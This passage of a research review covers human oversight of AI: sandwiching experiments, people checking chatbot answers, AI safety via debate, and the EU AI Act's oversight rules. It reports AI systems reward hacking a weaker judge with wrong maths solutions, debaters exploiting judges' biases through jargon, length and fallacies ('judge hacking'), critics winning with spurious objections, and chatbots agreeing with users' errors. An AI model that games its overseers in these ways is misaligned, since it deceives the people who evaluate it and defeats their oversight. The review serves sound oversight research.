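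Feeling better informed after a course is weak evidence that the course worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy higher afterwards than a comparison group did (55.2 against 51.4). The study was about resistance to persuasion, so it doesn't show whether they would catch more errors. In the French study, pupils' own accounts of their knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot.

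A study of hospital nurses in Romania, *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, found that those who knew more about the rules on AI were much more likely to follow procedure when using a warning system. But the study surveyed the nurses only once, and conscientious nurses may simply be more likely both to learn the rules and to follow them.

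### Training the expert or changing the task

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for educating users, many of whom don't know that a model's explanations can be inconsistent or misleading. It also suggests giving them simple summaries of how well a system is likely to perform, information that the participants with ChatGPT lacked. Training has the further advantage that people can apply it to tasks that nobody has redesigned.

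A doctor may know that models make mistakes and still not check their output, because checking takes time. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Adding a link to the source on the rating form makes a reference quicker to look up, which a course can't do.

Wrong advice still misled many of the doctors in the Pakistani trial after they had been trained. In the follow-up, traffic lights and accuracy ratings improved trained doctors' scores, so changing the task helped in a way that the course had not.

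*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews several ways to reduce over-reliance on AI, including delaying its advice, showing how certain it is and having people decide first. It notes that explanations alone do not do so. Earlier work described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, whereas sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The benefit of sources presumably depends on the sources being real, or on someone opening them.

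*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested two changes to a task with 704 participants: feedback on their thinking and rewards for effort. The feedback reduced how much people handed over to an AI assistant, but neither change significantly improved how accurately they predicted their own test scores. Most research on over-reliance has used decisions with a right and a wrong answer, so its findings may not apply as well to judging a long memo or a reply to a patient.

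Training and task design can be combined. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice and assess the patient themselves before looking at the AI's suggestion. The practice is training, and the software could require the independent assessment. To find out which matters more, a developer could randomly assign raters to the practice, the required assessment, both or neither, then count the planted errors each group missed and the correct answers it wrongly rejected.

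For a company with thousands of contractors, a fixed step, such as opening every reference, is probably the better place to start, because one person who knows how models fail can write it for everyone. But the step covers only the failures that person thought of. When a new model fails in an unfamiliar way, raters will need to know enough about AI to suspect a problem that the form doesn't mention.

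## Non-experts supervising a model, with experts as the standard

Raters who know both the subject and AI are hard to find, so a developer may have to start with people who have one kind of knowledge and supply the other. Courses for doctors start with people who know the subject, while researchers who study scalable oversight usually coach non-experts in how to question a model. Their standard experiment is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of the experts who check the result.

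### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it further and ran the first simple test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They explain it with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model is trained on far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. They ask whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or anything clinicians have written.

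The non-experts can question the model, compare its answers or train it further, and they stop when they are convinced it is reliable. The experts get involved only after that, when they examine how the model behaves and compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. The non-experts have succeeded if their model is as good. If it isn't, the researchers change the method of supervision and start again.

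The long-term aim is a method that works the first time, without anyone checking the result. If a future system knows more than every expert, people will have to supervise it without an answer key, much as the non-experts do here. Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people with little software expertise guide a model as it writes requirements for a program, and an expert who was not involved judges the document.

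### The 2022 test

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Their participants could talk to the model but not train it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Another five answered 100 questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and had only five minutes for each question. All ten had help from an early Anthropic chatbot, and later answered other questions without it.

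| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the chatbot, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot's best score, and much higher than they did alone. On MMLU, an individual with the chatbot closed about 40% of the gap between the chatbot's best score and the experts' score of 90%. That gap is uncertain, because the test's creators guessed that a committee of experts would score 90%. On QuALITY, the "experts" were people who had time to read the story.

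The results leave out one participant from each group. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the chatbot. Keeping them would have broken the assumption that supervisors lack knowledge the model has, but leaving them out made it harder to notice when the chatbot didn't help.

The remaining participants were not domain experts, but the researchers taught them a fair amount about AI. In the instructions, they warned participants that the chatbot tended not to contradict itself, and suggested restarting the conversation to clear an old mistake. They also advised participants who were reading a story to search it for any passage the chatbot quoted. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. They came to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long arguments, and noticed that it sometimes agreed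 with their misunderstandings.

They were still overconfident. The group's combined answers had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### When the experts are wrong

Sandwiching treats the experts' answers as correct. If the experts are wrong, a supervisor who makes the same mistake gets credit for it, and one who avoids it loses a point.

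*ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, shows that relying on one expert can be risky. Eight chemists answered 600 of its questions and averaged 73.3%. A panel was much more reliable, since at least five of the eight chose the labelled answer on 94% of the questions. When two or three chemists got a question wrong, they usually chose different wrong answers. One chemist scored 94.1% in his own specialty, so many of the errors may have been on questions outside a chemist's specialty.

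A panel of experts is less useful when its members share a mistake, as the web-conversion experts seem to have done. It also cannot provide a single standard when its members disagree about what a good answer is. For example, the three psychiatrists who rated answers about suicide would have given a non-expert supervisor three different standards.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

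Bowman and colleagues thought participants had done well partly by cross-examining the chatbot. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found reason to doubt this. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. There was no such difference on QuALITY.

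Longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since people presumably ask more about harder questions. But the pattern fits a simple strategy that requires no skill in questioning the chatbot, where people give their own answer if they know it and otherwise accept the chatbot's.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the whole MMLU result. Each question had four options, so someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. The participants' unaided score of 57.2% implies that k was about 0.43. If they had accepted the chatbot's answer to every other question, and it was right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored

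0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

Participants actually scored 75.4%. The calculation is generous because it assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know, and that the chatbot does no worse on the questions people find hard. Their score is not good evidence that they could tell when the chatbot was wrong, though the calculation doesn't prove that they used the strategy.

The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, below the 76.8% that participants achieved. The difference may come from some participants checking the chatbot's answers, since they could ask for a quotation and look for it in the story.

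On these assumptions, the strategy scores k(1 − m) higher than the model alone, where m is the model's accuracy. The gain is about 18 points for the 2022 chatbot, but it would be only 2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. That smaller gain would disappear if people were wrong about even a few of the answers they thought they knew.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that people would seldom know the answer to. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked (typically about seven minutes) and then answered again. They could not look anything up.

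The researchers told their participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Each person had four questions, and the model had answered exactly three of them correctly when asked directly beforehand. The researchers also taught participants techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as restarting the conversation, asking about each option separately and testing the model on specific facts.

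Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

The published figures make it possible to work out where they lost ground:

| Model's original answer | Number of questions | Participants' final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 82% |
| Wrong | 192 | 37.5% |

Participants corrected more than a third of the model's mistakes but rejected about 18% of its right answers. Because right answers were three times as common as mistakes, participants lost more right answers than they gained. By Tang and Lin's condition, they needed to correct mistakes at more than three times the rate at which they rejected right answers, but the ratio was only about two.

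Some of the questioning worked. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it said, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions is less promising with newer models, whose wrong answers may be consistent. It would also fail against a model that was good at deceiving people.

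Half of the participants began by reading two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made them less inclined to follow the model, and they did better than the other group on the questions it had got wrong. Overall, they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but their improvement from their first answers was not significantly larger than the other group's. The researchers also had not planned the analysis that showed the benefit on wrong answers, so it needs repeating. That benefit is still the most encouraging result in the experiment, because supervision is supposed to catch the model's wrong answers.

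### Looking things up

People who check an AI's work can usually go online, so Recchia and colleagues allowed this in a second experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, in much the same subjects as before. For each question, the freelancers rated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

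Freelancers without the list scored 74%, and those with it scored 73%. Each had spent about 16 hours on research, but on average they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The list may have failed because many of its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert's research.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among the last 39 freelancers, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, an answer about surgery might contain five true statements and a false conclusion. A reader who checks the five statements and finds them true may well feel surer of the conclusion, although none of them establishes it.

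That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show that seeing GPT-4's answer was the cause. A quick search may itself mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. A fair test would randomly assign some people to do the research without seeing an answer first.

The researchers recruited ten people who worked without AI, but did not assign them at random. They averaged 73%, almost the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. If most people accept an AI's answers, their scores will cluster around the AI's own. Its help may therefore lower the best checkers' scores while raising the worst checkers' scores, though ten people are too few to establish this.

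### A more recent model

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people could add to GPT-5-mini. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered questions testing knowledge, fact-finding, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, and the majority answer of the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time.

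The researchers then tried a reversed version of the strategy, using GPT-5-mini's answer when the model was confident and people's answers otherwise. This raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have added 8.9 points. But the model's confidence was a poor indicator of which questions those were.

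On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

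### Experts who are new to AI

Companies that hire doctors and lawyers to rate answers reverse the sandwiching setup. Their supervisors know the subject, but many haven't had the coaching that Bowman's and Recchia's participants received.

Experts should do better at answering what they know and deferring to a model on the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer feels sure of the answer to 70% of questions and is right on 95% of those. If the lawyer accepts the model's answers to the other questions, and the model is 75% accurate throughout, the combined accuracy is 89%, well above the model's own. If the model is 95% accurate, the combined accuracy is also 95%, so the lawyer adds nothing.

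The strategy also depends on the lawyer having good reasons to feel sure. AI literacy matters here because a lawyer who doesn't know that models invent cases may feel sure of an answer because it cites cases.

Recchia and colleagues asked the freelancers about professional experience in medicine and law, and found no significant link between that experience and the freelancers' results. This is weak evidence about experts working in their own field, because few participants had such experience and the analysis looked for an effect across all the questions, including those on Lojban, where medical or legal experience doesn't help.

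Other studies come closer but leave out part of the comparison:

- **Experts judging a research assistant.** In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts evaluated a system that answers questions about scholarly literature. Only one set out to check its citations, although others came across incorrect ones by accident. Several knew something about chatbots, and one explained an answer by saying that the system "wants to please". Knowing about one kind of failure evidently doesn't lead people to check for another.
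- **Experts scoring teaching videos.** For *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored videos on their own and then again with an AI's scores in front of them, some of which the researchers had deliberately changed by two points or more. Because the experts first scored the videos without AI, the researchers could see whether they abandoned a sound judgement. But everyone in the study was an expert.
- **Doctors given wrong diagnoses.** The Pakistani trial used planted errors too, but every doctor in it had taken the same AI course.

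No published experiment appears to compare people with and without domain expertise while also varying what they know about AI, so it is unknown how much an expert's inexperience with AI weakens their feedback, or whether coaching would make up for it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that people familiar with the bias a dialogue exploited followed it just as often as others, which gives some reason to doubt that coaching would help.

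Recchia's questions would suit such an experiment. Researchers could recruit lawyers and surgeons, give all of them questions on both law and surgery, and coach a random half in how models fail. Each person would be an expert on some questions and a layperson on others, which avoids comparing two groups who may differ in other ways. Some of the model's answers should contain errors of law or medicine, and others should cite invented sources, because coaching might help people catch only the invented sources.

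Unlike in ordinary sandwiching, expert opinion alone could not serve as the answer key, because other experts who were new to AI might miss the same errors. It would be safer to use planted errors, a legal database or patients' outcomes.

### Whether developers use these methods

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. They say this in a review of earlier work and did not survey the companies, which may use undisclosed methods.

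Whether automatic review counts as scalable oversight depends partly on how broadly the term is defined. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic's safeguards for AI-written code include automatic reviews, and people step in only in exceptional cases. A review that helps an engineer judge the code would fit a broad definition, but if no engineer looks at the result, the review has replaced the human supervisor.

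Engineers at AI companies usually know both software and AI, so lack of time is a bigger problem for them than lack of knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues warn that the amount of such work could overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

They propose that independent auditors choose pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody on the team could explain a piece, work that depended on it would stop until somebody could. They knew of no published safety regime for leading AI developers that made such a test a condition of continuing. Unlike sandwiching, the test doesn't require an answer key, but people can understand a piece of work and still miss an error in it.

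## Human judges in debates between AI systems

In the sandwiching experiments, people had to find a model's mistakes themselves, by questioning it or searching the web. In a debate, a second AI system looks for the mistakes, and a person decides which system to believe. Someone who knows little about medicine or AI might catch an error they would have missed alone, if they can tell a good objection from a bad one.

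### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check directly. A round has four steps:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true, useful information.

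The debates are zero-sum, and training pushes both systems towards whatever wins. After training, a system can give its answer without needing a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, but the first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If both systems are good at the game, each has already used its best objection, so the judge can decide from this one line of argument without hearing others, such as those about beaches or flight times.

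The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the winning strategy because an opponent would expose any lie. If the premise is false, the training will teach AI systems to lie skillfully.

The premise holds for counting prime numbers. Suppose a system claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when the true figure is 78,498. A judge who can only test one number at a time would need up to a million tests to check this. In a debate, the system also has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The system then divides it in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the system and its opponent disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

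Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. Let H be a judge who can say yes or no in a reasonable time. With one reply from an opponent, the honest answer to question q is yes if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means there is an argument x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y. Each further round adds another layer of argument and reply. With enough rounds and perfect play, debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions the judge could check directly.

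The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge, not a person. When the classifier saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. The liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

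The liar in this experiment could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them. Real arguments are messier, and a dishonest system might make one so long that nobody, including its opponent, can find the flaw in it. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, presents a version of the game designed to deal with this problem.

### What a judge has to be able to do

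Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they want to hear. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. An honest debater who starts from a premise that the judge rejects may fail to persuade the judge.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested that debate would amplify a judge's existing strengths or weaknesses. Debaters could help a strong judge overcome biases, but they would learn to exploit a weak judge. Debate might therefore work only when the judge is above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell offered this as an intuition and did not know whether most people are above the threshold.

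In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", people who judge debates unusually well, just as some amateur forecasters have predicted world events better than many professionals. Brief training in probability improved people's forecasts even a year or two later, so judging might be teachable too. Developers could also stop using people who judge badly, as long as this did not bias which judges remained.

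The two papers ask a judge to do roughly the following:

- follow an argument they could not have produced, and notice when it contradicts itself
- check the fact on which the dispute finally turns, such as a quoted sentence
- give up a belief when the better argument goes against it
- count one exposed falsehood against a debater, even if the debater's other points still sound convincing
- accept that a question has no clear answer when a debater shows why

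The list does not include domain expertise. Debate is meant to let people judge questions beyond their own knowledge, and Irving and Askell wanted the judges in experiments not to know the answer beforehand. They warned that expertise in a field may be quite different from skill at judging debates. Expertise can reduce bias, but expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

Judges still have to understand the question. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater hadn't noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater.

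Neither paper lists AI literacy, and in principle the opposing system can supply it. A lawyer who has never heard of invented citations doesn't need to be suspicious if that system says a case does not exist and suggests looking it up. Avianca's lawyers did much the same in *Mata*. But the judge has to look it up rather than take either side's word, and has to remember that training rewards both systems for winning, so a confident tone is not evidence. An expert used to honest colleagues might lack this small piece of AI literacy.

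### Debate compared with consultancy

Researchers test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. An early comparison, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debate did better than consultancy, but such a test rewards debaters partly for quoting evidence that the judge lacks.

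*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) covers ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants recruited through Prolific chose between a true and a false statement, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither of which had any hidden text, then defended one statement each in three turns of up to 100 words, and the participants chose again. In consultancy, a single copy defended an assigned statement, true or false, and answered the judge's questions.

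| Who judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Individuals, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individuals, debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People about to discuss the debate with others | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| People about to discuss it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Groups, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

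The study reports 507 human judgements, but these cover all of its experiments. The main result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, is consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers at first and 53 afterwards. Those people started well below the 50% that guessing would give. If their first answers had been unlucky guesses, guessing again would have raised their score to about 50%, which would account for more than half of the gain.

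Combining the three groups that answered the question their debate had covered gives a steadier estimate. The published percentages imply that these groups had about 324 members in total. Their accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%, so debate seems to have helped, but the judges still got about four answers in ten wrong.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The consultancy group had about 80 members, and the 9-point difference in final accuracy between it and the main debate group could easily be chance. Making the consultant defend a false statement half the time also puts consultancy at a disadvantage. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), debate beat consultancy by 10.0 points on claims about COVID-19, where the consultants defended randomly assigned positions. On climate claims, the consultants defended the position they preferred, which was correct 92.5% of the time,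 and debate's advantage was only 3.8 points. The topics also differed, so the smaller advantage may not be due to how positions were chosen. But a chatbot at work normally chooses its own answer, so the 3.8-point figure may better predict how much a professional would gain from adding an opponent.

In Carro's study, consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. The same happened to Recchia's freelancers when they researched GPT-4's answers. Judges' confidence was more informative after a debate. They were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

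### When one side uses rhetoric

Carro's debaters had to defend false statements, but nobody told them to use tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, tested what happens when one side uses them. For four detective stories with known culprits, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one dialogue and decided who was guilty.

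Of the 68 dialogues, four were plain versions, one for each story. In the other 64, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four techniques: planting an early impression and returning to it (anchoring), logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. They applied each technique equally often to the side that was right and the side that was wrong.

Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a statistically significant effect, though the estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. The estimate for jargon was 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8). Only about 80 people saw each technique, which is too few to detect effects of this size reliably or to tell which technique moved verdicts most.

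The researchers also screened the manipulations on six AI judges. They kept a rewritten dialogue only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it; otherwise they regenerated it. The 8.6 points therefore apply to rhetoric selected because it worked on language models. The effect on people might be smaller with unselected rhetoric and larger with rhetoric tested on people.

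A further limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and kept the other side's from the plain version. In a real debate, the opponent could have put the jargon into plain words or pointed out the fallacy. The study shows that judges respond to these techniques, but it provides little evidence on whether replies, which the debate proposal relies on, would undo the effect.

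Only 30% of participants could say which side had been manipulated. That group chose the manipulated side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Recognising the technique may have helped them resist it. But participants answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased.

Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order may not explain the difference, because that side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier.

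### Judge hacking and juries

Researchers had to tell these systems which techniques to use, but a system trained to win debates could find its own. If judges reliably make a certain mistake, training will reward arguments that lead to it. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking, a term they take from a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. In the abstract of a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) explains that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots". A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, addresses the same problem and treats training judges as part of designing a debate.

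Average accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge is always wrong about disputes that depend on conditional probability, which make up 10% of a test set, and right about all others. The judge scores 90%, but a dishonest system that learns to turn every dispute into one about conditional probability will win nearly all of them. If the judge's errors were instead random lapses, the system could not exploit them, and the judge would still be right 90% of the time.

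Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. A jury helps when the jurors' errors are largely unrelated, because an argument that exploits one juror's weakness fails on the others. If the jurors share an error, the same argument can mislead all of them, and adding jurors may then make a wrong verdict more likely.

Carro and colleagues tested group judging by combining individual verdicts. After a debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. If three independent judges were each right 61% of the time, their majority would be right in 66% of cases. The result is consistent with people making mostly independent mistakes, but judging from the percentages, there were probably only 72 groups, which is too few to be sure.

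Discussion did not make the judges more accurate. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A developer could therefore collect votes without holding a meeting.

This was a fairly easy test for a jury. The participants knew little about the topics, so they shared few firm misconceptions, and the debaters did not know who was judging them or what the judges believed. Five cardiologists would know far more, but they would have learned it from similar textbooks and colleagues, so they might share misconceptions. A jury that mixes knowledge of the domain with knowledge of AI might be more usefully diverse. A pharmacist new to AI and an AI engineer who knows no pharmacology would probably fall for different arguments. No published study seems to have tried such a jury.

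### Replacing the human with a weaker AI judge

Training requires far more verdicts than human judges could supply. From the start, Irving and colleagues expected a model trained on human verdicts to judge most debates. Researchers have now tried the simpler approach of using an existing, weaker language model as the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts replace people's. The model wrote a solution, and in the debate version it also played a critic that attacked the solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts judged the solution correct, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

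Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but staying at the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

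Debate alone did not prevent judge hacking. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every round, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a real mistake. They believe that debate training will lead to judge hacking by default unless developers add such restrictions. They also describe similar work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

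*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models working on code and logic puzzles, without any training. Debate improved the verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection rather than check it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the distinction between checking an objection and summarising it is useful for human judges too. A doctor, for example, might read an objection and note that "the systems disagree about the dose" without checking the dose.

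Carro's AI judges also had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. One likely reason is that AI judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges' errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in panels built from one model family, and that mixing families did not make the errors independent. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, by the formula that Dooskin applied to the web experts.

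An AI judge saves labour because it can give millions of verdicts at little cost, but those verdicts may be wrong. Kenton and colleagues could detect reward hacking because maths problems have known answers. For a legal memo or a treatment plan, a developer would have to compare the AI judge's verdicts with those of lawyers or doctors. People would still choose the judge, write its instructions and set the word limit.

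Some failures would show up without an answer key, such as a critic that wins almost every round. But it would take an answer key to catch a mistake that the experts and the AI judge share, such as trusting a citation because it is well formed.

### What an expert judge would change

None of these studies asked professionals to judge debates in their own field. An expert judge would probably differ from a layperson in at least three ways.

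An expert judge can reject some false claims at once, whereas a layperson has to wait for the opposing debater to expose them. This should make experts more accurate, but nobody has measured this in a debate. Debate could also help experts less, because a critic has less to offer a judge who already knows the answer. That would fit the results of Elasky and colleagues, though their judges were all language models.

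Testing this would also require better questions than those Carro and colleagues used, which no domain expert had checked. They counted as true the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A tissue engineer might well disagree, depending on what counts as an organ, and would lose a point because of their expertise.

Domain experts start a debate with stronger prior beliefs than non-experts do. A judge who is 95% sure of an answer gives it odds of 19 to 1. To bring that judge down to 50%, the opposing debater needs evidence that is 19 times as likely to exist if the answer is wrong as if it is right. A clever argument is seldom that strong, though a document the judge can open might be. Strong prior beliefs help when the expert is right, which will usually be the case, but they do harm when a whole profession believes something outdated, because the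 honest debater then faces the judges who are hardest to persuade.

Researchers have tested this only on members of the public. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, debate's advantage over consultancy on COVID-19 claims was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. Carro's less confident judges gained about 4 points more from debate than the more confident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both results tentatively suggest that debate helps people least when they are confidently wrong. Neither result shows how a professional would react, because a sceptic's belief about a vaccine and a senior doctor's belief about a drug have different origins.

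**Trust in professional language.** The only test of jargon is the detective study, whose 7.2-point result was inconclusive and whose readers had no relevant expertise. Experts could be harder to impress with jargon, because they know the terms and can tell when a sentence full of them is empty. But if they lack AI literacy, they may also take fluent jargon as a sign of expertise, as they would in a colleague, which could make them easier to impress.

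Researchers could test whether clinical language helps the false side persuade physicians by showing them the same debate in two versions, one with the false side's case in clinical language and one with it in plain words. Half of the debates should let the opponent answer the revised speeches. If clinical language helped the false side win more often only when the opponent could not reply, the debate would be working as Irving and colleagues intended.

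## What European law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has rules for the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety part of one, that needs outside safety approval, such as a medical device (Annex I). It can also be high-risk because of its purpose, such as hiring, education or credit scoring (Annex III). The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

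### Who has to do what

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", it must enable the overseers to:

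- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
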